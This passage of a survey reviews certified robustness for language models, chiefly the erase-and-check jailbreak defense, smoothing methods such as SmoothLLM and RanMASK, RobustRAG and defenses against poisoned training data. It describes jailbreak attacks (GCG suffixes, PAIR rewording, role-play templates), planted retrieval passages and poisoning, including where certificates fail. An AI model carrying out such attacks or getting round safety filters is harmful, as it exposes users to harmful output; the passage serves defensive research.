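Memory is another limit. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) note that standard bound-propagation programs must keep all weights and bound coefficients on one GPU. In 32-bit format, the weights alone of an 8-billion-parameter model take up 32 gigabytes, more than the competition's GPUs hold. Vorobyov and Ilyushin divide the work among several GPUs using two methods adapted from large-model training. This reduces the memory each GPU needs but doesn't tighten the bounds.

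*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies verification methods to GPT-2, an early language model with 12 layers and 124 million parameters, but does not give strict proofs for the whole model. It checks the model's next-token predictions under very small changes to the model's internal representation of the text, using a safety multiplier. With a multiplier of 1.5, some results were false. Raising it to 2 eliminated the false results in 450 tests on GPT-2 and a smaller model, but lowered the main success rate, at a radius of 0.002, from 54% to 40%. Because the multiplier was chosen for passing these tests, it might still fail on others.

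Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead verified parts of GPT-2 separately, because verifiers could not yet handle the whole model. They studied replacement networks, which are simpler networks that researchers train to imitate a layer in order to interpret it. For each layer, they proved a limit on how far the replacement could differ from the original over a set of inputs based on paraphrases. Training one replacement with bounds in the loss reduced this limit by about 90%. They also verified replacements for layers of Llama 3.2, which has about a billion parameters.

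Such results can be combined into a proof about all of GPT-2 only if each layer's outputs fit inside the input box that the next layer's proof assumes. CoVeNN uses the same assume-guarantee reasoning. The boxes are still too small, by a factor of five at the sixth layer, and enlarging them would loosen the bounds. *BlockCert* (2025) combines results for the blocks of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter chatbot, but relies on measured errors and an unproved assumption about how fast each block's output can change. It explicitly claims no formal guarantee for all inputs.

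Ladner and colleagues cite ZonoGPT, a 2026 paper from the NeuralSAT team whose title describes it as a step towards verifying large GPT models.

### Which changes to a text should count

A verifier could let each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token, move within a small ball. This makes the problem resemble image verification, but almost none of the points in the ball correspond to real text. A ball with a radius as small as 0.002 probably contains no other token's embedding, so the original text is probably the only real text that a certificate for it covers.

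*One Picture Paints a Thousand Words* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2023) divides more realistic changes into changes to characters, words and whole sentences. Word changes are the easiest to define. A researcher lists the permitted synonyms for each word in a sentence, and the certificate has to cover every combination. A ten-word sentence with five synonyms for each word has 6¹⁰ versions, about 60 million, so testing them one by one soon becomes impractical.

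Two groups used interval bound propagation for this in 2019. Robin Jia, Aditi Raghunathan and others certified text classifiers against word substitutions, and Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, certified them against a set of substitutions fixed in advance. A simple version of the method draws the smallest box around the embeddings of all permitted words at each position, then propagates the boxes through the network. One calculation covers all 60 million sentences, and the computation it needs hardly depends on the number of synonyms.

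The boxes also contain points that are not word embeddings. Suppose two synonyms have the embeddings (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the network adds the two coordinates. The sum is 1 for either word, but the box also contains (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the bounds are 0 and 2. The convex hull, here the line segment between the two embeddings, gives exactly 1. Ladner and Althoff describe an input set that uses a convex hull for each word.

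Synonym certificates have a narrow scope. They depend on the list of synonyms, and a word that can replace another in one sentence may change the meaning of another sentence. They also assume that the number of words stays the same. Inserting a word at the beginning shifts every later token, which changes how a transformer represents those tokens.

### safeNLP and the embedding gap

The safeNLP benchmark in VNN-COMP covers changes to whole sentences. Casadio and three others proposed it, with two tasks related to safety. In one, a classifier must recognize when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. The other concerns medical questions, where a chatbot's advice could do harm. Ladner and colleagues describe how the proposers built each instance:

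1. They took a sentence from the class that the classifier should recognize and generated variants with the same meaning. Programs changed characters and words, and Vicuna, a language model, rewrote whole sentences.
2. Sentence-BERT, another language model, turned each variant into an embedding. The benchmark uses 30 numbers per sentence.
3. They drew the smallest box in this 30-dimensional space that contains all the variants.
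4. The verifier has to prove that the classifier gives the correct label at every point in the box.

The classifier has one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs and two outputs, with 4,226 parameters in total. It is small enough that α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 instances in 2026, with a limit of 20 seconds each. The proof starts from the numbers that Sentence-BERT produces for a sentence, so no verifier analyses Sentence-BERT itself, which is far larger than the classifier.

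As a result, the verified box does not exactly match the sentences it represents. It contains many points that no sentence produces, so a counterexample may not correspond to anything a user could write. It may also miss valid paraphrases, because the proposers drew it around only the variants they generated.

A rough calculation shows how much a box might miss. Suppose it contains 20 variants, and someone generates one more in the same way. In any one dimension, the new variant has a 2 in 21 chance of being the lowest or highest, and so falling outside the box. If the 30 dimensions varied independently, the new variant would lie inside the box only about 5% of the time. With 100 variants, this would rise to about 55%. The dimensions of real embeddings are not independent, and users don't write like a paraphrasing program, so the true figures could be higher or lower. A larger box would include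 more paraphrases, but also more points that are not sentences, and perhaps sentences with a different meaning that should get the other label.

### What a proof could establish about a chatbot

The researchers who proposed safeNLP suggest using verified classifiers as filters in front of larger systems. They mention EU legislation that requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human when a user asks. A company could place the robot-question classifier in front of its chatbot and return a fixed disclosure whenever the classifier recognizes the question. A proof for one box would then guarantee the disclosure for every message whose embedding lies in that box, regardless of the language model's output. The guarantee would not cover a paraphrase whose embedding lies outside the verified boxes.

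The language model's own intended behavior is much harder to specify in a form that a verifier can check. None of the work described here defines "harmful medical advice" that precisely. A second classifier could supply a definition by scoring the chatbot's answers, but a proof would then show only that the answers score well, and the classifier could be wrong about which answers are harmful.

Researchers can state some properties of a language model precisely, such as that its most probable next token stays the same when a user replaces a word with a synonym. But Ladner and Althoff found that replacing a single word changed GPT-2's predicted next token in 21% of cases, and no sound verifier can certify those cases. Such a change may be harmless, since a sentence can usually continue in several acceptable ways. A chatbot's answer also consists of many tokens, each added to the input for the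 next, so a proof about one token covers only a small part of the answer.

*Vertex-Softmax* observes that research has shifted to other kinds of guarantee for large language models. Some cover a program wrapped around the model, some give statistical bounds over a distribution of prompts, and some enforce rules on an agent's actions while it runs.

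## Certifying a prompt filter by erasing tokens

A norm ball or a list of synonyms limits an attacker to small changes. Someone who wants harmful instructions from a chatbot has no reason to keep changes small, and can add a string of nonsense longer than the request. In 2023, Zou and colleagues published Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a program that searches for such strings. With 20-token suffixes, their attack succeeded up to 84% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

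*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023, presented at the 2024 Conference on Language Modeling) proposed erase-and-check, a defense with a proof against added tokens. It protects a safety filter, a classifier that labels prompts harmful or safe before the chatbot answers. The proof uses only the filter's labels, so the filter can be a language model far too large for a verifier to analyze.

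### The procedure and its proof

In its simplest form, erase-and-check takes a prompt and a limit d, and has three steps:

1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter again. Repeat until d tokens are gone.
3. Label the prompt harmful if the filter flagged any version, and safe otherwise.

Suppose each word is one token, d is 4, and an attacker sends "Explain how to commit tax fraud hilt thou ordinary". The three nonsense words may lead the filter to label the full prompt safe. But the third shortened version is "Explain how to commit tax fraud", and if the filter flags that, erase-and-check labels the full prompt harmful.

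The general proof is just as short. Let P be a harmful prompt that the filter flags, and let α be a suffix of at most d tokens. Erasing as many tokens as α contains turns P + α back into P, which the filter flags. The attacker's method doesn't matter, and neither does knowing the filter's weights. If the filter's answers are partly random, the same argument gives

P(erase-and-check flags P + α) ≥ P(filter flags P).

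On a set of harmful prompts, the detection rate under any such attack is at least as high as the filter's rate on the unaltered prompts.

The proof treats a prompt as a list of tokens, but a real system receives text and has to split it into tokens. The end of the request and the start of the suffix can merge into one token, so that erasing tokens cannot recover P exactly. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) notes that even an extra space between a prompt and a suffix can change the tokens considerably. Erasing one character at a time would avoid the problem but require more checks.

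### Added tokens anywhere in the prompt

Kumar and colleagues extended the method to two broader attacks. In an insertion attack, the attacker places one block of tokens anywhere in the prompt, so erase-and-check tries erasing every block of up to d consecutive tokens. In an infusion attack, the attacker scatters up to d tokens through the prompt, so erase-and-check tries erasing every set of up to d tokens. In both cases, one of the shortened versions is the original prompt, so the same proof applies.

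The number of checks grows very differently. For a prompt of n tokens, including any that the attacker added, the suffix mode needs d + 1 checks and the insertion mode somewhat fewer than n·d. Infusion needs one check for every way of choosing up to d tokens. With n = 100 and d = 3, that is

1 + 100 + 4,950 + 161,700 = 166,751.

Each extra check is also another chance to flag a safe prompt. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, k checks would produce at least one with probability 1 − 0.999ᵏ. The table shows the results for a 100-token prompt. The times assume about 3 milliseconds per check, estimated from published running times for a small filter on short prompts.

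| Mode | Checks | Time | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix, up to 20 tokens | 21 | 0.06 seconds | 2% |
| Insertion, up to 20 tokens | 1,811 | 5 seconds | 84% |
| Infusion, up to 3 tokens | 166,751 | 8 minutes | almost 100% |

Two inserted blocks of up to 20 tokens each would need about 1.3 million checks, and infusion of up to 20 tokens would need about 7 × 10²⁰. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that infusion is infeasible for long attacks. They knew of no attack that scattered tokens this way, but included infusion to show that the method could adapt to new threats.

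In practice, false alarms on the shortened versions of a prompt are correlated, because the versions resemble one another. A filter that classifies one correctly will usually classify similar ones correctly too, so the actual false alarm rates can be much lower than those in the table.

### Results on AdvBench

Kumar and colleagues tested two filters. The first was Llama 2, a chat model from Meta, which they instructed to answer "harmful" or "not harmful". They told it to answer "not harmful" when a request was unclear or too short, and erasing tokens produces many such fragments. The second was DistilBERT, a much smaller language model that they trained as a classifier. Its training data included shortened versions of safe prompts, labelled safe, but not shortened versions of harmful prompts, because part of a harmful request may be harmless.

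The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, Zou and colleagues' set of 520 blunt requests, such as one for a video tutorial on committing fraud. Llama 2 detected 92% of them. DistilBERT detected all 120 that Kumar and colleagues had kept out of its training and validation data. By the theorem, these detection rates are also the certified accuracies in all three modes.

The safe prompts came from ChatGPT, which was asked to write 520 "safe and useful prompts". With a suffix limit of 20 tokens, erase-and-check labelled 97% of them safe when using Llama 2. With DistilBERT, it labelled 98% of 120 test prompts safe and ran up to 20 times faster.

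Llama 2 did worse in the broader modes. Its accuracy on safe prompts fell faster under insertion, and Kumar and colleagues stopped at 12 erased tokens. DistilBERT still passed 98.3% of safe prompts when they erased blocks of up to 30 tokens. With infusion of up to six tokens, it passed 99.2% but took 28 seconds per prompt.

The test prompts were very short, so these results look better than they would in ordinary use. The safe prompts averaged about 14 tokens, so at a limit of 20 or 30 the filter usually went as far as erasing the whole prompt. A 14-token prompt has only 105 blocks to erase, however high the limit, which explains why the average time in insertion mode barely rose, from 0.28 seconds at a limit of 10 to 0.30 at both 20 and 30. A 100-token prompt would need 17 times as many checks at a limit of 20, and the published results don't show how many false alarms those would cause.

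The safe and harmful prompts were also easy to tell apart. The safe ones asked about topics such as supply and demand or the life of Marie Curie, and few were borderline. DistilBERT was trained on 400 prompts from AdvBench, the same collection as its test prompts, so its 100% score is weak evidence of how it would handle requests written in another style.

### What the certified accuracy measures

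The filter's certified accuracy equals its accuracy on unaltered harmful prompts, so it stays the same for every limit d, whereas an image classifier's certified accuracy falls as the radius grows. Kumar and colleagues did not graph the filter's certified accuracy because all the bars would have been the same height. The only drawbacks of a higher limit are a longer running time and more false alarms.

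A filter that labels every prompt harmful therefore has a certified accuracy of 100%. Certified accuracy is meaningful only alongside the share of safe prompts that pass, which has no certificate. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they must measure this share empirically, and the 97% and 98% are their measurements.

The certificate still protects against attacks that defeat the filter alone. GCG attacks on the DistilBERT filter reduced its detection rate from 100% to zero with only 12 added tokens. Erase-and-check provably keeps the rate at 100% on the same prompts, for any suffix within the limit. The remaining task is the more ordinary one of recognizing harmful requests that have no suffix.

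The filter detects 92% of plain requests on average, but an attacker can look for requests among the 8% it misses. Llama 2's answers also varied from run to run. If the filter caught a request 92% of the time and its errors were independent, someone who sent it ten times could have up to a 57% chance of getting it through at least once. Kumar and colleagues say that the defense can be no better than its filter.

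Erase-and-check would raise some false alarms even with a perfect filter. The question "How can I steal a car in Grand Theft Auto?" is about a video game, but erasing its last four words leaves "How can I steal a car", which a careful filter might reasonably flag. Erase-and-check would then block the harmless question. Any defense with the same guarantee has this problem, because it must flag a harmful request whatever short suffix follows, even one that changes the request's meaning.

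Chen and colleagues make a similar point about long suffixes. If a procedure always checks the beginning of the prompt on its own, a request that the filter flags there stays flagged whatever follows, so the certified radius is infinite. If the filter misses the request, the radius is zero. They warn that an infinite radius can mislead, because even a short suffix, such as an instruction to refuse and explain the danger, may make a harmful request harmless.

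The certificate also covers only harmful prompts, so an attacker may still be able to make a safe prompt look harmful. Kumar and colleagues reply that users have little reason to get their own safe prompts rejected. This is convincing when the user writes the whole prompt, but many chatbots now also read web pages and e-mails. Someone who writes a web page could include a phrase that triggers the filter and stops the chatbot from reading the page.

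Finally, the theorem applies to the filter's label, not the chatbot's reply. The chatbot may still refuse a prompt that the filter labels safe, or give a harmful answer to it.

### Comparison with majority voting

Kumar and colleagues also adapted randomized smoothing to suffix attacks, using the shortened prompts as the noisy copies. This procedure labels a prompt harmful only if the filter flags most of its shortened copies.

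With d = 20 there are 21 versions, so at least 11 must be flagged. If the attacker adds l tokens, l of the versions still contain at least part of the suffix, and in the worst case the filter labels all of these safe. The other 21 − l versions can supply a majority only if l is at most 10. In practice the limit is often lower, because a request stops looking harmful after a few of its own words are gone. Kumar and colleagues proved that the longest suffix that voting could certify is at most

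min(s − 1, d/2), with d/2 rounded down,

where s is the number of versions of the original prompt that the filter flags. If it flags only four, the certificate covers at most three added tokens. On 50 AdvBench prompts, erase-and-check certified many more than voting could at useful suffix lengths.

The advantage comes from the voting rule. Smoothing needs a majority because an image classifier has to protect every label, but a safety filter mainly has to protect the label "harmful", so a single vote for that label can be enough. Lowering the smoothed filter's threshold from a majority to one vote would turn it into erase-and-check, with its extra false alarms.

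### Faster versions without a proof

Kumar and colleagues also proposed three faster defenses that check only some of the shortened prompts. None has a certificate, since each can skip the one shortened prompt that the proof depends on. They tested all three with the DistilBERT filter against GCG suffixes of up to 20 tokens.

| Defense | How it chooses what to erase | Harmful prompts detected | Time per prompt |
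|---|---|---|---|
| RandEC | Checks a random 30% of the shortened versions | over 90% | under 0.03 seconds |
| GreedyEC | Erases the token whose removal most raises the "harmful" score, nine times | over 94% | under 0.06 seconds |
| GradEC | Uses gradients to adjust a weight between 0 and 1 for each token, 100 times | 76% | under 0.4 seconds |

GreedyEC wrongly flagged fewer than 4% of safe prompts. It also works the same way wherever the added tokens are, which helps when the defender doesn't know what kind of attack to expect.

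RandEC's success suggests that GCG suffixes are fragile. RandEC checks a random 30% of the versions, so it checks the exact original prompt only 30% of the time, yet it detected over 90% of the attacks. The filter must often have flagged versions that still contained part of the suffix or were missing part of the request.

But the GCG attack targeted only the filter, not the complete defenses. A stronger attack could search for a suffix that still fools the filter after any number of the suffix's tokens are erased. Tramèr and colleagues had broken thirteen image defenses by designing an attack for each, so these detection rates are weak evidence that the defenses would stop a determined attacker.

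### Attacks outside the certificate

*JailbreakBench* (2024), a public benchmark of attacks on chatbots, includes an independent test of erase-and-check. The test used an erase limit of 20 and Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded without a defense and with erase-and-check.

| Attack | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
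| PAIR | 69 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 71 → 2 | 34 → 1 |
| GCG | 80 → 17 | 3 → 1 | 47 → 3 | 4 → 2 |
| Role-play template | 90 → 1 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Template with random search | 89 → 24 | 90 → 25 | 93 → 8 | 78 → 10 |

*JailbreakBench* called erase-and-check the most solid defense in this comparison, but the theorem explains little of its success. The certificate does not cover PAIR, which uses a second language model to rewrite the request, yet PAIR almost never succeeded. GCG adds a suffix, which is the kind of attack the certificate was designed for, and it still succeeded on 17% of requests to Vicuna. A suffix within the limit can get through only if the filter would also have missed the plain request. These failures therefore suggest that Llama Guard missed the plain requests, that the suffixes exceeded the limit, or that the text was split into tokens differently.

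The test was also easy because it reused attack prompts that had worked on the undefended chatbots, without adapting them to the defense. The most effective attack, which combines a hand-written template with an optimized string, still succeeded between 8% and 25% of the time. In a separate check on 100 harmless requests, refusals did not increase substantially.

Rewording is the more basic gap. If an attacker replaces the words of a request instead of adding to them, erasing tokens cannot restore the original. The reworded request is a new prompt, and the certificate is only as good as the filter's accuracy on it. Kumar and colleagues named changes to the harmful prompt itself as a direction for future work.

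Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested six open-weight models with prompts that use role-play, invented scenarios and other fluent wording. These attacks succeeded about as often with erase-and-check as without it, and erasing more tokens made no difference. The exact figures may be unreliable, because part of the paper wrongly describes the method as a majority vote. But the theorem gives no reason to expect a better result, because the prompts averaged about 400 tokens and the story around a request can be far longer than the number of tokens the filter can practically erase.

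Erase-and-check is also often criticized for the amount of computation it needs. In suffix mode, the number of checks grows only in proportion to the limit. The checks also run on the filter, which can be much smaller than the chatbot. *Adversarial Suffix Filtering* (2025) describes the computation as exponential, on the grounds that the method runs the defended language model many times. That objection is fair for infusion but too harsh for suffix mode.

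### Successors from 2025 and 2026

Later work has mostly returned to smoothing, partly because random changes can give certificates against edits other than additions. *AdaptDel* (2025) deletes tokens at random and certifies a text classifier against any mix of up to r insertions, deletions and substitutions.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) keeps a random subset of the tokens that carry a prompt's meaning. If a prompt has N such tokens and the attacker changes r of them, a random subset of k tokens avoids all the changes with probability

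C(N − r, k) / C(N, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With N = 20, k = 5 and r = 2, this is about 55%. The attacker can influence only the other 45% of subsets. A label that wins at least 95% of the votes on the original prompt therefore keeps its majority. With three changed tokens, the attacker can influence 60% of the subsets, and this argument can no longer guarantee a majority. Keeping fewer tokens would allow more changes but leave the filter less text to judge.

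Chen and colleagues found that such certificates may not be able to get much larger. They replaced tokens at random and used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the filter. On 50 AdvBench prompts, the average certificate covered 2.02 substituted tokens. They also estimated by hand how many tokens would have to change to remove each prompt's harmful meaning. By these estimates, a filter that agreed with their judgment could certify at most 2.12 substitutions on average. A few words carry most of the meaning of a short request, so a much larger certificate would have to cover harmless prompts too.

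Their smoothed filter also came close to erase-and-check's rule that one flagged version is enough to label a prompt harmful. It applied that label if the average score over the random versions exceeded 0.000046, which for a yes-or-no filter means flagging about one version in 22,000. When they raised the threshold to 0.1 in six of their test settings, the average radius fell to zero. Each certificate used a million samples, more than the number of versions erase-and-check must test to cover infusion of three tokens in a 100-token prompt.

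*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) also builds on smoothing. Its defense disrupts the prompt and then repairs it, which is meant to block attacks while keeping the chatbot helpful.

Two other papers from 2026 analyze a filter's internal representations instead of tokens. Erase-and-check assumes, without proof, that the filter recognizes harmful prompts. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) address this assumption in *Beyond Red-Teaming*. They trained three filters on toxic text and drew boxes around the internal representations of 10,000 harmful examples. The last step of each filter is a weighted sum, so interval arithmetic gives the exact lowest score in a box. Every box contained a point that the filter would label safe.

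As in the safeNLP benchmark, these points may not correspond to any real text, and Kezins and colleagues could not turn them back into prompts. The boxes can also leave out many of the harmful examples they are meant to cover. For a filter based on Llama 3.1, a single box built from 9,900 harmful examples contained only 23% of new ones.

*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) certifies that small changes to every token's embedding won't switch a filter's label from safe to harmful or from harmful to safe. Like other certificates for small embedding changes, this one doesn't cover an added suffix or a reworded request.

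### Use outside research papers

There is little sign of erase-and-check outside research. Its code is public, and the OECD lists the method in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, under *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*. The inventors' universities also publicized it, the University of Maryland in *UMD and Harvard Researchers Develop Robust Defense Against Malicious AI Prompts* and Harvard in *Certifying LLM Safety Against Adversarial Prompting*. None of this is evidence that a company has used it to protect a chatbot.

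In May 2026, Kezins and colleagues wrote that the safety claims for the most prominent filters rested entirely on red-teaming, in which people or programs try to break a system. These filters included Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic developed for its Claude models.

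## Other certificates for language models

Erase-and-check certifies a filter in front of a chatbot. Other researchers have tried to certify text classifiers, the chatbot's own answers, and the actions of agents, which are programs that let a language model use tools such as e-mail. Most of their methods don't analyze the transformer's internals, so they can work with very large models, but each depends on assumptions about the attacker, the prompts or the surrounding system. Defenses without proofs have done badly against attackers who adapt to them. Chen and colleagues reduced the robustness of most of the non-random prompt defenses they tested to nearly zero.

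### Replacing and masking words at random

Gaussian noise has no direct equivalent for words, so smoothing a text classifier requires another kind of random change. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) replaces each word with one chosen at random from a list of up to 100 related words, classifies many such versions of the text, and returns the most frequent label. The certificate covers an attacker who may swap every word for a synonym.

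The proof compares the lists. If an attacker swaps a word for a synonym, the random replacements come from the synonym's list, which shares many entries with the original word's list. Let oi be the smallest share of entries that word i's list has in common with the list of any of its synonyms. For a text of n words, no attack can change the frequency of any label by more than

q = 1 − o1·o2·…·on.

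The attacker can lower the top label's probability by up to q and raise its rival's by up to q, so the answer is safe if the top label leads by more than 2q. With ten words and an overlap of 95% each, q is 0.40 and the lead must exceed 80 percentage points. At an overlap of 90%, q is 0.65 and no lead is large enough. SAFER can still certify long texts because words from a group of fewer than 100 linked synonyms share the same list, so swapping one for another doesn't change the prediction.

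An attack that swapped words cut the accuracy of BERT, an early language model from Google, from 91% to 20.1% on IMDB, a collection of film reviews. With SAFER, Ye and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 87.35%. On a smaller network that earlier researchers had certified with interval bounds, SAFER raised certified accuracy only from 79.7% to 81.2%, so most of the improvement came from being able to use BERT.

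This certificate assumes that the attacker uses the defender's table of synonyms. Zeng, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, introduced RanMASK, which doesn't need a table. RanMASK makes many copies of the text, hides a random selection of words in each, classifies each copy from the remaining words, and takes a vote. The attacker may change any d words in any way, including by misspelling them, as long as the number of words stays the same.

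For a text of n words, of which each copy keeps k, the share of copies that contain at least one changed word is

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) counts combinations, as before. With 50 words, five kept and five changed, Δ is 42%. The attack can't affect the other 58% of copies. If the correct label has more than 92% of the votes on the original text, it therefore keeps a majority even if the attack flips every copy it can reach.

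Zeng and colleagues tried to lower this requirement. An attack can take votes from the correct label only in copies that already had that label, so they multiplied Δ by β, the share of affected copies that had it. This is valid if β is known for the words the attacker changes. But they estimated β for randomly chosen words, found it close to the label's overall share of votes, and used that share instead. In the example, this lowers the required share from 92% to 87%.

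The estimated certificate can be wrong because an attacker doesn't choose words at random. Suppose the correct label has 88% of the votes, and the attacker picks five words such that every copy containing any of them gets the correct label. These copies make up 42% of the total, and the attack can flip all of them. That leaves the correct label with 46% of the votes, although the estimated certificate declares the text safe. For a similar method that masks each token independently, Chen and colleagues proved that a certificate based only on the vote share must subtract at least the full share of affected copies.

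RanMASK's published results are therefore estimates of robustness. Zeng and colleagues reported that more than half of the texts in AG News, a set of news items sorted by topic, withstand any change to five words. For SST-2, a set of single sentences from film reviews, the number was two. According to *MaskPure* (2024), the five-word result on AG News requires hiding 90% of each text, and the number falls to two when 60% is hidden. Heavy masking reduces accuracy only slightly on AG News, because a few words often reveal an item's topic, but Zeng and colleagues found it hard or impossible to train a classifier on SST-2 with 90% of the words hidden.

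*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026; first posted in December 2025) applied the idea to OpenAI's GPT-3.5. A language model picks out the most informative words of the input. CluCERT then makes 1,000 copies with random synonyms, groups them by meaning, and counts votes only from the largest group. The table shows the average number of changed words its certificates cover. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and SelfDenoise is an earlier method in which a language model fills in the masked words.

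| Method | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

CluCERT was also about 6.8 times faster than SelfDenoise, because it takes synonyms from a dictionary and similar lists instead of generating them with a language model.

These certificates have the same weakness as RanMASK's, since Wang and colleagues estimate the factor that multiplies Δ in the same way. The proof also assumes that two copies are identical whenever they keep the same words, but a synonym for an attacker's word can differ from a synonym for the original. Nor does the proof account for attacks that change which group of copies is largest.

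The GSM8K result also shows that "any changed word" is a poor fit for some tasks. In a mathematics problem, a one-word certificate covers replacing "three" with "four", which should usually change the answer.

Some certificates for safety filters do not rely on estimated factors. Chen and colleagues certified a filter based on Llama 3 8B against an average of 6.41 token substitutions, assuming attackers can change only the tokens in a suffix.

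### SmoothLLM and its vote

A chatbot can answer a prompt in many ways, so its answers are hard to put to a vote. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) reduces the vote to whether each answer is harmful. It makes N copies of a prompt and randomly alters a fixed percentage of the characters in each. The chatbot answers every copy, and a separate judge classifies each answer as harmful or safe. If more than half are harmful, SmoothLLM returns one of the harmful answers. Otherwise it returns one of the safe ones.

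The certificate is a calculation of how often this vote defeats an attack. Suppose each copy independently receives a safe answer with probability s. The chance that a particular set of t copies receives safe answers and the rest do not is sᵗ(1 − s)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, and there are C(N, t) such sets. The defense succeeds if at least half the answers are safe, so its success probability is

Σ C(N, t)·sᵗ·(1 − s)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over every t from N/2 (rounded up) to N.

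With ten copies, the success probability is 99.4% when s is 0.8, 62% when s is 0.5, and 15% when s is 0.3. Voting therefore helps only if most altered copies are already safe.

To calculate s, Robey and colleagues assumed that an adversarial suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that it stops working exactly when at least k of its characters change. For example, if a prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and SmoothLLM alters 24 at random, an average of ten altered characters fall in the suffix. If k is 6, s is the chance that at least six fall there, which is about 0.98. This ignores the small chance that a random replacement is the same as the original character.

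The SmoothLLM formula assumes that an attack suffix stops working when altered, but an attacker can look for one that still works. An image certificate, by contrast, covers every change within a radius.

Robey and colleagues based the assumption on suffixes made by GCG, which usually stopped working when 10% of their characters were altered. On Vicuna, GCG succeeded 98% of the time without a defense and less than 1% of the time when SmoothLLM used more than six copies and replaced random characters. SmoothLLM did less well against PAIR's reworded requests, only halving PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4.

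They also attacked SmoothLLM directly, using suffixes optimized against a smooth approximation of it, and found these no stronger than ordinary suffixes. Chen and colleagues used a stronger attack with 20-token suffixes, which reduced the refusal rate for harmful requests to between 62% and 68% on three models. They think even these figures overstate SmoothLLM's robustness, because its randomness makes effective suffixes hard to find.

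SmoothLLM also makes ordinary answers worse, since the chatbot reads misspelled prompts. With 20 copies and 5% of characters altered, Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. GCG needs about 256,000 queries to make one suffix, while SmoothLLM typically uses at most 20 per prompt. Robey and colleagues argue that this difference favors the defender, but an attacker can reuse the suffix, while the defender has to run the extra copies for every user.

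Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the k-unstable assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna and found that it doesn't hold. As more characters changed, the success rate of attacks fell steeply but never reached zero. For GCG suffixes on Llama 2 with randomly replaced characters, they fitted the curve

success rate = 0.292·e^(−0.376k) + 0.013,

which levels off at 1.3%. They therefore replaced the assumption with a weaker one: after at least k changes, the attack still works with probability at most ε. The lower bound on s is then the earlier value multiplied by 1 − ε.

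In a worked example, Kumarappan and Mehrotra set ε at 5%, as the risk an organization might accept. The smallest k that meets this limit is 6, where the curve gives 4.4%. For the 240-character prompt, s is then at least 0.98 × 0.95, or about 0.93. They suggest ten copies for a success probability of 95%, although their formula gives more than 98% with three.

The new certificate is more realistic, but it still depends on past attacks. Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume that the attacker doesn't adapt to the defense, and they tested only models with 7 billion parameters. The vote is also a weak point, because the formula needs ε to hold for each suffix and they estimated it as an average over many. If 5% of suffixes survive every alteration and the rest never do, the average is 5%, but the surviving suffixes will win the vote however many copies SmoothLLM makes.

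### Votes among separate passages or training sets

A vote among model outputs gives a stronger guarantee when an attacker can influence only some of them. Many chatbots retrieve passages from the web or a database before answering a question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The language model normally reads all the passages together, so someone who plants a false passage can change the answer.

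RobustRAG, described in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024), divides the retrieved passages into groups, has the model answer separately from each group, and combines the answers. One corrupted passage can then affect only one group's answer. The proof assumes a limit on the number of corrupted passages but not on their content.

Combining the answers is the hard part, because a simple vote would count different wordings of the same answer separately. Asked for the highest mountain, for example, the model may answer "Mount Everest", "Sagarmatha" or "Everest is the highest". RobustRAG can instead count keywords across the answers and ask the model to write a final answer from the frequent ones. Or it can combine the probabilities that the separate runs assign to the next token, and generate the most probable token only if it has a clear lead.

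Suppose there are ten passages, each in its own group, and RobustRAG keeps every keyword that appears in at least four answers. If an attacker replaces one passage, a keyword found in six answers still appears in at least five, and one found in two appears in at most three. Keywords found in three or four answers may be kept or dropped, so a certificate has to cover the final answer in each case. Separating the passages makes it hard for the model to answer a question that requires facts from two of them.

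The same idea protects against poisoned training data. The defender splits the training examples into 100 separate sets, called shards, trains one model on each, and takes a vote over the models' outputs. Each example belongs to only one shard, so one poisoned example can change at most one vote.

If the vote is 60 to 40, nine switched votes make it 51 to 49, and a tenth makes it a tie. The answer therefore withstands nine poisoned examples but not necessarily ten. In general, each switched vote reduces the lead by two, so the answer withstands k poisoned examples if the lead is at least 2k + 1. The proof makes the worst-case assumption that a single poisoned example in a shard gives the attacker complete control of the model trained on that shard.

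This guarantee was designed for classification, where a model outputs one label. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, explain why it fails for generated text. A language model chooses each token based on the tokens before it, so a certificate for the tenth token applies only if the first nine are unchanged. If poisoning changes the second token, the models vote on the tenth using different input.

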